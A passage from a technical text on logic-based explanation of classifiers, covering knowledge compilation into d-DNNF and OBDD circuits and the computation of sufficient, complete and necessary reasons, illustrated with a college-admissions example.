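It has no single-literal clause and its variables are all connected, so the compiler splits, say on a. If a is true, the second clause forces b to be false, and the last clause becomes c ∨ d. If a is false, the first clause forces b to be true, and the third clause becomes c ∨ d. The compiler meets c ∨ d twice and compiles it once, as c ∨ (¬c ∧ d). With D standing for this shared part, the result is

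(a ∧ ¬b ∧ D) ∨ (¬a ∧ b ∧ D)

Simplifying the CNF first gives a better result. Since c ∨ d holds in both cases, it can replace the last two clauses. The formula then falls into two independent parts at once, and the compiler returns

((a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b)) ∧ (c ∨ (¬c ∧ d))

Both circuits give 2 × 3 = 6 satisfying assignments. Independent parts help much more in large formulas, because k independent variables need only one split each, while k interdependent variables can need 2ᵏ splits.

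The circuit compiled from a classifier still contains the variables we added for the gates. We can forget them by replacing their literals with true. Forgetting does not preserve determinism in general, but it does here if we first remove the parts of the circuit that can never contribute to a true output. If one instance made both inputs of an or-gate true after the replacement, the original circuit would have two satisfying assignments for that instance with different values for the added variables, but each instance has at most one. The result is a d-DNNF over the features alone. If we need an or-decomposable circuit, we can compile the negated classifier in the same way and negate the result.

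The added variables also slow compilation, but preprocessing can remove some of them. Lagniez and Lonca ran the compiler d4 on 1,425 formulas, with a limit of one hour and 32 GiB of memory for each. It compiled 1,251 without preprocessing. Simplifications that keep the formula logically equivalent, like the one above, raised this to 1,259. Removing variables whose values follow from others through simple gates raised it to 1,306.

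Running many machines at once helps with harder formulas. *A Distributed Framework for Compiling and Reasoning with d-DNNF* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides a formula into cases by fixing some of its variables in different ways, and each worker compiles its cases with d4. The cases don't overlap, so a single deterministic or-gate can join the compiled pieces, which can stay in the workers' memory while the workers answer queries. On formulas from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with 15 minutes each, d4 alone compiled 76, while the distributed compiler compiled 69 with one worker, 83 with two and 113 with 127. The 127 workers thus compiled about 50% more formulas than d4 alone, as one expects when compilation time grows exponentially. On some formulas the distributed version was slower than d4, probably because dividing up the cases disrupted the order in which d4 would have chosen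 its variables.

Both collections are general benchmarks, not sets of classifiers, so we can't infer from these success rates how often a trained forest or network would compile.

### Does it scale?

This approach works only for small models. Even with the 2026 algorithm, 62 of the 554 Bayesian network problems did not finish in four hours, and none had more than 30 features. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* names reasoning about large networks as the main bottleneck for every logic-based method, even though it studies binarised networks, the kind best suited to logic. Current language models have billions of weights, non-binary activations and long text inputs, and nobody has come close to compiling one. The expander argument also rules out a compiler that can handle every network.

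One reply is to compile a single neuron. The O(nW) bound makes this realistic even for thousands of inputs, if we accept some rounding. But a neuron deep inside a network takes its inputs from other neurons, so its circuit explains its firing only in terms of their activity. That may interest someone studying the network's internals, but a loan applicant can't learn from it which of their characteristics determined the decision. Most modern networks also use continuous activations, and rounding each neuron's output to 0 or 1 may change the network's behaviour a great deal, since the errors pass through many layers.

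Another option is to compile the network's behaviour only near the instance we want to explain, as the query-learning method does. An image with 256 black-or-white pixels has about 2.8 million neighbours that differ from it in at most three pixels, few enough to test one by one. For at most ten pixels the number is almost 3 × 10¹⁷, so a circuit would be much more useful there. The guarantee is exact but holds only near the instance. For example, we might learn that certain pixels determine the decision as long as no more than ten others change. This is often enough for checking robustness, but it is weaker as an explanation, because the decision could still depend on the other pixels when more than ten of them change.

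Approximation scales best. We can train a decision tree to imitate a large model and compile the tree. Darwiche describes a related family of methods that only query the model, which he notes scale better but give no hard guarantees. But a claim such as "these features settle the decision" applies to every possible setting of the other features, so a single exception makes it false. With 60 binary features, a tree that disagrees with the original model on one instance in a million still disagrees on about 10¹² instances. The explanation may well cover some of these, and we can't find out without reasoning about the original model.

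We can also train models that are easy to compile. Decision trees are the simplest example. For neurons, we can require integer weights with a small total. Finding the best such neuron is NP-hard if we train it to separate the classes directly, but takes pseudo-polynomial time if we model how the features are distributed within each class. *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* proposes changes to the design and training of binarised networks for the same purpose.

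## Sufficient reasons: which features settle a decision

Greg's admission has two sufficient reasons, E ∧ ¬F and E ∧ W. Each guarantees the decision whatever his other features are, but would not if any of its conditions were removed.

A sufficient reason is a prime implicant that contains only characteristics of the instance. It is a prime implicant of the classifier's function f if the decision is positive, and of ¬f if the decision is negative.

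A second applicant, Nina, failed the exam, is applying for the first time, has poor grades and has never worked. Her rejection also has two sufficient reasons, ¬E on its own and F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W. Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, because the whole instance guarantees the decision and we can remove characteristics until removing any more would break that guarantee. Two instances that share a sufficient reason always get the same decision.

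Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) introduced these sets as PI-explanations, where PI stands for prime implicant, in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) independently called them abductive explanations in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. Abductive reasoning looks for hypotheses (here, the characteristics) from which an observation (here, the decision) would follow. The name "sufficient reason" comes from Darwiche and Hirth.

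Sufficient reasons vary widely in length. Shih and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier to identify the party of a member of the US House of Representatives from 16 key votes, and compiled it into an OBDD with 630 nodes. Its decision on one Republican had 30 sufficient reasons, and the shortest two contained nine votes each. Darwiche describes a neural network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its decision on one 256-pixel image had a sufficient reason of just three white pixels. The network classifies every image with those three pixels white as a zero, including images of random noise.

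With numeric features, sufficient reasons can be too specific. The earlier decision tree for age and BMI lowers its BMI cut-off from 30 to 27 at age 18 and to 25 at age 40. For a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the only sufficient reason is the full instance, "age at least 40 and BMI at least 27 but below 30". Darwiche therefore also describes general sufficient reasons, which may replace a characteristic with a weaker condition that the instance meets. This patient has two, "age at least 18 and BMI at least 27" and "age at least 40 and BMI at least 25". With binary features, the two notions coincide.

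### Dropping characteristics one at a time

To find a sufficient reason, we start with all the characteristics of the instance and go through them in any order. For each one, we test whether the others that remain still guarantee the decision. If they do, we drop it permanently, and otherwise we keep it.

The final set S guarantees the decision, because we dropped a characteristic only when the rest still guaranteed it. S is also minimal. Suppose a smaller part T of S were enough, and let c be a characteristic in S but not in T. When we tested c, the other remaining characteristics included all of T. Adding characteristics to a set that guarantees a decision never destroys the guarantee, so those characteristics were enough without c and we would have dropped it. This contradicts c being in S.

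For a positive decision, each test is a validity test after conditioning, which we can do on a d-DNNF by counting. Here is the procedure for Greg, first in the order E, ¬F, ¬G, W and then in the reverse order:

| Characteristic tested | Others remaining | Completions admitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | ¬F, ¬G, W | 1 of 2 | keep E |
| ¬F | E, ¬G, W | 2 of 2 | drop ¬F |
| ¬G | E, W | 4 of 4 | drop ¬G |
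| W | E | 7 of 8 | keep W |
| *Reverse order:* W | E, ¬F, ¬G | 2 of 2 | drop W |
| ¬G | E, ¬F | 4 of 4 | drop ¬G |
| ¬F | E | 7 of 8 | keep ¬F |
| E | ¬F | 4 of 8 | keep E |

The first order gives the reason (E, W) and the second gives (E, ¬F). Any sufficient reason can be found this way, by testing the characteristics outside it first. Each of these can be removed because the reason itself remains and is enough to settle the decision. After that, none of the reason's own characteristics can be removed, because a sufficient reason is minimal.

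For a negative decision, the conditioned circuit must be unsatisfiable. If we test Nina's ¬E first, we condition on F, ¬G and ¬W, which leaves E ∧ (0 ∨ 0 ∨ 0). This is unsatisfiable, so we drop ¬E and keep the other three characteristics. If we test ¬E last, we drop the other three, and ¬E is the whole reason.

The definition refers to prime implicants of ¬f, but the procedure never builds a circuit for ¬f. This matters for d-DNNF because nobody knows whether a d-DNNF can be negated in polynomial time. An instance with n features takes n tests, each requiring one or two passes over the circuit. For 60 features and a circuit with a million wires, that is on the order of a hundred million steps.

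The same procedure works without compilation. Ignatiev and colleagues write the model as a set of constraints and use a solver to check whether any input with the remaining features gets a different decision. They applied this method to neural networks whose units output the larger of 0 and a weighted sum, which their solvers can handle exactly. This avoids the risk of an exponentially large circuit, but each of the n tests is a hard problem, and the tests must be repeated for every new instance.

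### Which circuits allow it

*Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that finding one sufficient reason takes polynomial time in any language that allows conditioning, the satisfiability test and the validity test in polynomial time. On the 2002 map, this covers d-DNNF and its subsets, such as FBDD, OBDD and MODS, as well as IP and PI. It also covers SDDs and some forms outside that map, including conjunctions of parity constraints such as x ⊕ y ⊕ z = 1. It does not cover CNF or DNF, because each allows only one of the two tests in polynomial time. A 2020 result had required forgetting and the implicant test as well as conditioning, which excluded OBDDs, SDDs and d-DNNFs.

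DNNF lacks the validity test, so the procedure explains rejections but not admissions. Huang and colleagues show that using a separate DNNF for each class solves this, as long as every instance belongs to exactly one class. To check that some characteristics guarantee a class, we condition the circuits of all the other classes on those characteristics and test that none is satisfiable. With two classes, we use the DNNF for rejected applicants to explain admissions and the DNNF for admitted applicants to explain rejections.

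The method requires all the circuits to be small. The expander formulas don't meet this requirement, since they have no small DNNF, although their negations do. Zhang and Darwiche's compiler for Bayesian networks already fits the method because it builds a decomposable circuit for the instances outside each class. Satisfiability tests on that circuit alone are enough to explain every decision for the class.

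### One reason, the shortest reason, all the reasons

The procedure finds a reason from which nothing can be dropped, but much shorter reasons may exist. Consider the function x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ … ∧ x₆₀) on the instance where every feature is 1. If we test x₁ first, we drop it and end up with a reason of 59 features. If we test it last, the reason is x₁ alone. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), a paper on linear models that may decline to decide, treats finding a minimal explanation and finding a minimum-size one as separate problems, because the second requires a search among all the minimal explanations.

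Finding a shortest sufficient reason is hard even for decision trees. Deciding whether a decision tree's decision has a sufficient reason with at most k characteristics is NP-complete, as Darwiche and Ji (2022) recall in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*. Decision trees convert easily to d-DNNFs, so the problem is NP-hard for d-DNNFs too. It is also in NP, because a guessed set of characteristics can be verified in polynomial time. For general formulas the problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so compilation makes it easier, though it remains NP-complete.

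Ignatiev and colleagues give a method for finding a shortest reason that learns from failed guesses. For Nina, it could run as follows:

1. Guess the empty set. It does not guarantee rejection, since the college admits an applicant with E, ¬F, G and W. This applicant differs from Nina in all four features, so every sufficient reason must include at least one of the four.
2. Guess a smallest set that meets this requirement, say F. The college admits an applicant with E, F, G and W, who differs from Nina in E, G and W. Every sufficient reason must therefore also include ¬E, ¬G or ¬W.
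3. The smallest sets that meet both requirements have one characteristic. One of them is ¬E, which guarantees rejection, so it is a shortest reason.

Each guess is a smallest set that meets all the requirements so far, and every sufficient reason meets them too. The first guess that is a sufficient reason is therefore a shortest one. On a d-DNNF, checking a guess is quick, but there may be exponentially many guesses, and finding the smallest set for the next guess is itself NP-hard.

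Monotone classifiers are an important exception. A classifier is monotone if changing a feature from 0 to 1 can never turn a yes into a no. Shih and colleagues showed that the shortest reasons can be found in linear time for monotone classifiers given as OBDDs. In a positive decision, only features with the value 1 can appear in a sufficient reason. We therefore fix the other features to 0 and look for the admitted instance with the fewest 1s, which takes one pass over the circuit. A positive literal counts as 1 and a negative one as 0, an and-gate adds up the counts of its inputs, and an or-gate takes the lowest. The admissions rule becomes monotone if we replace F with "has applied before". For Greg we fix G to 0 and get 1 for E plus min(1, 1) for the two alternatives, so his shortest reasons contain 2 features.

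Listing all the sufficient reasons can take exponential time because there are so many. Suppose a classifier outputs yes if at least 30 of its 60 features are 1. Its OBDD has 930 nodes, but if all 60 features are 1, any 30 of them form a sufficient reason, and there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose them.

Huang and colleagues list the reasons using a satisfiability solver to avoid repeats. The solver works on a small CNF with one variable per feature, whose solutions are the sets of characteristics not yet ruled out. For Greg, the first solution might be the full set, which the deletion procedure reduces to (E, W). A new clause then excludes every set that contains both. The next solution might be (E, ¬F, ¬G), which gives the reason (E, ¬F) and another clause. The solver then returns (E, ¬G), which does not guarantee admission, so every reason must contain ¬F or W. It also returns (¬F,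 ¬G, W), which fails too, so every reason must contain E. With these two requirements added as clauses, the CNF has no solutions, so the list is complete. The method needs one solver call for each reason, one for each set that every reason must intersect, and a last call to confirm that nothing is left.

They tested it on decision trees trained on 11 public datasets and converted to d-DNNFs and SDDs. Listing every sufficient reason for one instance took less than 0.2 seconds with a d-DNNF and less than 0.02 seconds with an SDD. No instance had more than 36 sufficient reasons. The models were small (the largest d-DNNF had 484 nodes), so we can't tell from these results how many reasons to expect from a larger classifier.

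An OBDD can also be turned into a single diagram of all the reasons, which helps when there are too many to list. Shih and colleagues build this diagram by recursion on the variables. Let f₀ and f₁ be the function with W set to 0 and to 1. For Greg, the reasons without W are the reasons for f₀ ∧ f₁, because the decision has to hold for both values of W. The reasons with W come from taking the reasons for f₁ that are not enough for f₀ ∧ f₁ and adding W to each. Here f₀ is E ∧ (¬F ∨ G) and f₁ is E. The only reason without W is (E, ¬F), since Greg's poor grades rule out G. E is enough for f₁ but not for f₀ ∧ f₁, so adding W gives (E, W). On the voting classifier, restricting this recursion to the characteristics of the instance reduced the average size of the diagram from 2,144 to 139.

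### Reasons that hold with high probability

A sufficient reason with 40 characteristics is of little use to a loan applicant. Weakening the guarantee can shorten it. Given a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a set of characteristics is a δ-sufficient reason if the decision stays the same for at least a fraction δ of the ways to fill in the other features. With δ = 1, this is the ordinary guarantee that the decision never changes. Passing the exam (E) leads to admission for 7 of the 8 ways to fill in the other features, so E alone is a δ-sufficient reason for Greg's admission when δ = 0.85.

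Checking whether a set of features is a δ-sufficient reason on a d-DNNF only takes a count with those features fixed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) also shows that counting is unavoidable. If we could tell for every δ whether the empty set is a δ-sufficient reason, we could find the classifier's number of positive instances by binary search on δ. For the admissions rule, the empty set passes for every δ up to 7/16 and for none above it, so 7 of the 16 instances are positive.

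The deletion procedure, however, can now miss shorter reasons. In *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a classifier of three features that outputs no if exactly two of them are 1, and yes otherwise. Let δ be 5/8 and take the instance where all three features are 1, which gets a yes. Dropping any one feature leaves two possible instances, only one of which gets a yes, so the fraction is 1/2 and the procedure keeps all three features. But five of the eight instances get a yes, so the empty set is a 5/8-sufficient reason. The procedure cannot reach it without passing through sets that fail the test.

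When we drop a feature, the new fraction is the average of two fractions, one for the feature's original value and one for the opposite value. An average of 1 requires both to be 1, so an ordinary guarantee can never return once it is lost. If the guarantee only requires a fraction below 1, dropping a feature can restore it, because the fraction for the opposite value may be higher and raise the average. The proof that deletion gives a minimal set relied on a lost guarantee never returning.

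Arenas and colleagues proved that, even for decision trees, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient reason when δ is part of the input, unless P = NP. The same is true of finding a shortest one, for any fixed δ above 0. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the size of the shortest one is hard. For circuits in general, deciding whether there is a δ-sufficient reason of a given size is NP^PP-complete. For d-DNNFs, the problem is in NP, because we can verify a guess by counting.

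In practice, deletion still works well. It returns a set from which no single feature can be removed, and Izza and colleagues found in their experiments that these sets were usually fully minimal, meaning that no group of features could be removed either. In one of their examples, a naive Bayes classifier predicts whether a listener is young or old from which of five radio stations they like. For one listener, three of the five answers guaranteed the prediction. With one of those three removed, the prediction still held in 7 of 8 cases, which met a threshold of 0.85.

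For monotone classifiers, deletion always works if we drop features in the right order. For a positive decision, we first drop every feature with the value 0, since this can only raise the fraction of positive completions. Dropping any of the remaining features can only lower that fraction, so the original proof applies again. Arenas and colleagues note that this gives a polynomial-time method for every kind of monotone model on which counting is easy.

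A probabilistic reason is shorter, but applicants who satisfy it can receive different decisions. Passing the exam explains Greg's admission, yet the college rejects an applicant who passed but has never applied before, has poor grades and has not worked. The fraction also depends on treating all combinations of features as equally likely. On a d-DNNF we can instead give each feature its own probability, but correlations between features are harder to include.

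### Explaining by sampling

The best-known explanation tools only run the classifier, so they do not need a circuit or a set of constraints. LIME, for example, generates instances close to the one being explained, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the results. LIME's explanation describes this simple model, which may disagree with the classifier even on nearby instances.

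Anchors, a later method, is closer to sufficient reasons. An anchor is a set of feature values that makes the same decision highly likely when the other features are drawn from some distribution. Shih and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic extension of a PI-explanation. The main difference from a δ-sufficient reason computed on a d-DNNF is that Anchors estimates the probability by sampling, while counting on the d-DNNF gives it exactly.

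Sampling rarely finds rare exceptions. If one completion in a million changes the decision, a thousand random samples will miss all the exceptions 99.9% of the time. Darwiche and Hirth treat the output of both tools as an approximation of a sufficient reason. They call an explanation "optimistic" if it leaves out characteristics that a sufficient reason needs, and "pessimistic" if it includes unnecessary ones.

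*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) uses prime implicants as the standard for judging heuristic explanations, and notes that this requires a representation of the model as constraints. A large network may have no usable representation of this kind, and an estimate from samples may be the only option. When a d-DNNF exists, though, exact counting takes about as much computation as running the classifier many times, so there is little reason to sample.

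### Combinations that cannot occur

A sufficient reason must settle the decision for every way of filling in the other features, including combinations that never occur, such as a patient who is both over 40 and under 18. These combinations can stop the deletion procedure from dropping a feature, which makes the reason longer than real instances require.

One reply is to state which combinations of features are possible and ignore the rest. Suppose the college counts only its own work placements as work experience, and only people who have passed the exam can get one. Then every possible applicant satisfies ¬W ∨ E. Anyone with work experience must have passed the exam, so work experience alone guarantees Greg's admission. His sufficient reasons are now (W) and (E, ¬F), and the old reason (E, W) is no longer minimal.

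The deletion procedure needs only a small change to handle a constraint κ. It now compiles both κ and κ ∧ f into d-DNNFs. A set of characteristics guarantees a positive decision on every instance that satisfies κ exactly when the two circuits have the same model count after conditioning on that set. With W fixed, both counts are 4. With nothing fixed, the college admits only 7 of the 12 possible applicants, so the empty set is not enough. For a negative decision, the count for κ ∧ f has to be 0. Adding characteristics still never destroys a guarantee, so the proof that the result is minimal also applies here.

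The extra compilation may take a lot of computation, because conjoining κ and f without a shared variable order or tree may mean compiling again from a CNF. Someone also has to supply the constraints. Izza and colleagues listed the neglect of input distributions among the main challenges for logic-based explanation, because the distributions are not readily available, and cited work on input constraints as progress.

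Constraints can also make explanations misleading. Suppose the college records whether applicants come from a rich hometown, the classifier ignores this, and everyone from a rich hometown happens to have passed the exam and have good grades. If we add this regularity as a constraint, a rich hometown becomes a sufficient reason for admission, although changing it never changes a decision. This cannot happen without constraints, because the deletion procedure always drops features that the classifier ignores. It is therefore safer to use only constraints that hold by definition, like those on age ranges, and not patterns that merely hold in the data.

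## Complete and necessary reasons: what a decision depended on

One sufficient reason gives only part of what a decision depended on. The reason (E, W) explains Greg's admission without mentioning that he has applied before, although that could have made up for a lack of work experience. Darwiche and Hirth therefore join all the sufficient reasons for a decision with "or" and call the result the complete reason. For Greg it is

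(E ∧ ¬F) ∨ (E ∧ W)

or, more briefly, E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). The college admitted him because he passed the exam and had either applied before or worked.

The prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the sufficient reasons. In general, joining terms with "or" can create new prime implicants. For example, (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z) also has the prime implicant X ∧ Y, since the formula is true whenever X and Y are both true, whatever the value of Z. But this happens only if one term contains a variable and another contains its negation, which is impossible here because the sufficient reasons for a decision all take their literals from the same instance.

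Darwiche equivalently defines the complete reason as the weakest condition that guarantees the decision and uses only the instance's own characteristics, combined with "and" and "or". If the condition could also use characteristics the instance lacks, the weakest one would be the classifier's whole rule, and every admitted applicant would get the same explanation.

Another applicant, Susan, passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has good grades and has never worked. The college admits her too, but she doesn't satisfy Greg's complete reason. An instance satisfies it exactly when the characteristics it shares with Greg are enough for admission, and Susan shares only E with him, which isn't enough. Her own complete reason is E ∧ G.

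A complete reason can be far smaller than the list of sufficient reasons it represents. In the earlier example, the classifier requires at least 30 of its 60 features to be 1. If all 60 are 1, the decision has more than 10¹⁷ sufficient reasons, but its complete reason is the classifier's own rule, which has a small OBDD. Both the list and the circuit are impractical for a person to read, but we can run queries on the circuit.

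### Building a reason circuit

Darwiche and Hirth compute the complete reason for a positive decision from a decision-DNNF in two steps:

1. *Consensus.* To every or-gate (X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν), add μ ∧ ν as a third input.
2. *Filtering.* Replace every literal that the instance lacks with 0.

Consensus does not change the function, because the gate is already true when μ and ν are both true, whatever the value of X. Filtering can only change the output from 1 to 0, since an NNF circuit has negations only at its inputs. So whenever the filtered circuit is true, the decision still holds.

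The following table works through Greg's case from the bottom of the circuit, with the variables in the order E, F, G, W. A letter in square brackets stands for the gate that tests that variable.

| Gate | After consensus | After filtering with E, ¬F, ¬G, W |
|---|---|---|
| [W] | (W ∧ 1) ∨ (¬W ∧ 0) ∨ (1 ∧ 0) | W |
| [G] | (G ∧ 1) ∨ (¬G ∧ [W]) ∨ (1 ∧ [W]) | (¬G ∧ W) ∨ W = W |
| [F] | (F ∧ [G]) ∨ (¬F ∧ 1) ∨ ([G] ∧ 1) | ¬F ∨ W |
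| [E] | (E ∧ [F]) ∨ (¬E ∧ 0) ∨ ([F] ∧ 0) | E ∧ (¬F ∨ W) |

Without the consensus step, the four gates become W, ¬G ∧ W, ¬F and E ∧ ¬F. The last is a correct sufficient reason, but the reason (E, W) is lost. It holds for both values of F, but the original circuit splits it between the two branches of the test on F. Filtering deletes the branch for first-time applicants, the only one where work experience matters. The added input μ ∧ ν covers the cases in which both branches are true and does not contain F.

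Both steps take linear time. Consensus adds three wires to the six in a decision gate and its two and-gates, so the circuit grows by at most half. Darwiche and Hirth call the result a reason circuit.

Suppose the instance contains X. Consensus and filtering turn a decision gate on X into (X ∧ μ) ∨ (μ ∧ ν), which equals

μ ∧ (X ∨ ν)

In words, the branch that the instance follows must be true, and either X keeps its value or the other branch is true as well. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, recognised this as a case of a general logical operation, which they call universal literal quantification. For a literal ℓ and a function f it is

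∀ℓ f = (f with ℓ true) ∧ (ℓ ∨ (f with ℓ false))

Applying it once for each characteristic of the instance, in any order, gives the complete reason.

The operation is easy on CNFs as well as decision-DNNFs, because we only have to delete the literals that are false in the instance from each clause of the CNF. G is false for Greg, so E ∧ (¬F ∨ G ∨ W) becomes E ∧ (¬F ∨ W). This takes linear time for any CNF, although testing a CNF for satisfiability is NP-hard.

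More generally, filtering alone is enough for any or-decomposable circuit, in which the inputs of each or-gate share no variables. We can convert a decision-DNNF to this form by writing each gate as (¬X ∨ μ) ∧ (X ∨ ν), as we did for decision trees. A similar conversion for SDDs replaces each prime-sub pair p ∧ s with ¬p ∨ s and joins the results with "and". Zhang and Darwiche designed their compiler for Bayesian networks to output or-decomposable circuits for this purpose.

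### Explaining a rejection

For a negative decision, Darwiche and Hirth apply the same two steps to a decision-DNNF for the negated classifier. If the classifier is an OBDD, swapping its two leaves gives this circuit. In a general decision-DNNF, an and-gate may join two large subcircuits, and negating it produces an or-gate that tests no variable. Darwiche and Ji note that decision-DNNFs cannot be negated efficiently and conclude that we need a separate one for each class.

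But an or-decomposable circuit can represent the negation instead of a decision-DNNF. Swapping the and-gates and or-gates of any DNNF circuit and negating its literals gives an or-decomposable circuit for the negated function, so one decision-DNNF is enough for both kinds of decision.

For the admissions classifier this negation is

¬E ∨ (F ∧ (¬F ∨ (¬G ∧ (G ∨ ¬W))))

For Nina, who has nothing in her favour, filtering replaces ¬F and G with 0 and leaves ¬E ∨ (F ∧ ¬G ∧ ¬W), the disjunction of her two sufficient reasons.

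### Why reason circuits are easy to query

In a reason circuit, every variable appears only with the sign it has in the instance, so the circuit is monotone, meaning that no variable appears with both signs. The bottom-up satisfiability test failed on X ∧ ¬X because no assignment makes both literals true. In a monotone circuit, one assignment makes all the literals true, so the test is correct even if the inputs of an and-gate share variables. Similarly, a monotone circuit is valid exactly when it outputs 1 with all its literals set to 0.

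To negate the circuit, we swap its AND and OR gates and negate its literals, which gives another monotone circuit. To forget a variable, we replace its literal with 1. Both operations take linear time.

We can also check whether some of Greg's characteristics guarantee his admission by evaluating the circuit once, with those characteristics set to 1 and the others to 0. E and W together guarantee it, since 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 1) = 1, but E alone does not, since 1 ∧ (0 ∨ 0) = 0. The deletion procedure for finding a sufficient reason can use this check instead of counting.

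Counting itself does not become easy, because the negation-free CNFs on which it is #P-complete are monotone.

### Necessary characteristics

A characteristic is necessary for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason. To test this on the reason circuit, we set the characteristic to 0 and all the others to 1. The characteristic is necessary exactly when the output is 0. For Greg, setting E to 0 gives 0, but setting either ¬F or W to 0 still gives 1, because the other is still 1. Passing the exam (E) is his only necessary characteristic. With n wires and m features, finding all the necessary characteristics takes on the order of n·m steps.

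With binary features, we can also find necessary characteristics without a circuit. A characteristic is necessary exactly when changing it alone changes the decision. If the decision changes, every sufficient reason must include the characteristic, since a reason without it would still hold after the change. If the decision stays the same, the other characteristics guarantee it for both values of this feature, so they contain a sufficient reason. We can therefore find every necessary characteristic for a decision by a 60-feature classifier with 60 runs, each changing one feature of the original input, even if the classifier is a network that nobody can compile.

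Changing several necessary characteristics together may leave the decision as it was. Darwiche and Hirth illustrate this with the classifier

(X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z)

and the instance X, Y, Z. Its only sufficient reason is the whole instance, so all three characteristics are necessary, and changing any one of them gives a no. Changing both X and Y gives a yes again, with the new sufficient reason ¬X, ¬Y, Z. If a decision survives a change to necessary characteristics, it always does so for new reasons, because every old sufficient reason contained what has changed.

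Many decisions have no necessary characteristics. If 60 features are 1 and the classifier requires at least 30, flipping any one feature doesn't change the decision, so we have to look at sets of changes.

### Necessary reasons

A necessary reason is a minimal set of characteristics such that changing them together can change the decision. Greg has two, {E} and {¬F, W}. The college would have rejected him if he had failed the exam. It would also have rejected him if he had been a first-time applicant without work experience, but changing only one of those last two characteristics would not have been enough.

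Darwiche and Ji showed that the necessary reasons are the prime implicates of the complete reason. Greg's complete reason, E ∧ (¬F ∨ W), is a CNF whose two clauses are his two necessary reasons. The decision therefore stays the same as long as the instance keeps at least one characteristic from every necessary reason. With binary features, changing all the characteristics in one necessary reason, and nothing else, always changes the decision. Changing further features may change it back, as it did for X, Y and Z.

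We get the prime implicates of a monotone CNF by removing every clause that contains another clause. So if a classifier is written as a CNF, we can compute all the necessary reasons for a positive decision in polynomial time.

The two kinds of reason determine each other:

| | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Greg | {E, ¬F}, {E, W} | {E}, {¬F, W} |
| Nina | {¬E}, {F, ¬G, ¬W} | {¬E, F}, {¬E, ¬G}, {¬E, ¬W} |

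Each necessary reason is a minimal set that shares a characteristic with every sufficient reason, because undoing a decision requires changing at least one characteristic in every set that guarantees it. Likewise, each sufficient reason is a minimal set that shares a characteristic with every necessary reason. Ignatiev, Narodytska and two colleagues proved this duality in 2020, calling necessary reasons contrastive explanations. The method for listing Greg's sufficient reasons with a satisfiability solver already relied on it. That method found that every sufficient reason must contain E and must also contain ¬F or W, so his necessary reasons are {E} and {¬F, W}.

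Nina's necessary reasons are more useful to her than her sufficient ones because they show which changes would get her admitted. She has to pass the exam and change one other feature. The easiest to change is F, since her next application will not be her first.

We can read the necessary reasons for a decision tree's decision from its leaves. For each leaf with a different decision, we collect the characteristics of the instance that disagree with the path to that leaf, then keep the minimal sets. In the admissions tree, the path to one rejecting leaf is ¬E, which disagrees with Greg on E. The path to the other is E, F, ¬G, ¬W, which disagrees with him on ¬F and W. A decision therefore has at most as many necessary reasons as the tree has leaves with a different decision, while the number of sufficient reasons can be exponential.

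Other models don't have this limit. In the example with 60 features, changing any 31 of them changes the decision, so the decision has about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ necessary reasons.

### "Because" and "even if"

In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth used the term "necessary reason" to mean a decision's only sufficient reason. In that sense, Susan's admission has the necessary reason (E, G), and Greg's has none. In 2022, Darwiche and Ji introduced the meaning used here.

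Darwiche and Hirth say that a decision was made "because" of certain characteristics only if those characteristics form its complete reason. Under this rule, we can say that the college admitted Susan because she passed the exam and has good grades, but no single set of characteristics forms the complete reason for the decision on Greg.

They treat "even if" statements similarly, by changing some characteristics and computing the complete reason for the new instance. If Greg had never worked, the complete reason for his admission would be E ∧ ¬F. So the college would have admitted him even without work experience, because he passed the exam and has applied before. Checking such a statement requires building one new reason circuit and evaluating it about once for each characteristic named after "because".

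### Finding the shortest reasons

Because a decision can have a vast number of reasons, Darwiche and Ji developed two algorithms that find only the shortest ones. Both work on complete reasons that are monotone and or-decomposable, which we can obtain in linear time from decision trees, OBDDs and SDDs.

To find the shortest necessary reasons, the algorithm first computes the smallest number of changes that makes each gate false. This number is 1 for a literal. An or-gate is false only if all its inputs are, and its inputs share no variables, so its number is the sum of theirs. An and-gate is false if any input is, so its number is the smallest of theirs. For Greg, the number is 2 for ¬F ∨ W and 1 for E, so it is 1 for the output.

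At each and-gate, the algorithm then drops any input that exceeds the minimum, here ¬F ∨ W. It collects the remaining sets by pooling those from the inputs of each and-gate and, at each or-gate, combining one set from each input in every possible way. The running time is at most proportional to the number of wires times the number of shortest reasons. With binary features, the shortest reasons are also the closest counterfactuals, meaning the smallest sets of changes that alter the decision.

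Finding even one shortest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so the algorithm for finding them can take exponential time. It looks for all reasons of length at most k, starting with k = 0 and raising k until it finds some. At an and-gate, it finds short reasons for one input, then searches the other only for reasons that fit in the remaining length. For Greg, k = 1 fails because E already has length 1, which leaves no room for a reason for ¬F ∨ W. With k = 2 there is room for one more characteristic, and the algorithm finds both reasons.

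Darwiche and Ji tested the algorithms on fifteen classifiers: ten decision trees trained on public datasets and five decision graphs compiled from Bayesian networks. They explained 13,963 decisions, allowing 60 seconds for each, and compared the algorithms with standard methods that list every reason. The numbers of reasons below are averages for four of the classifiers, over the decisions that both the standard method and the new one finished.

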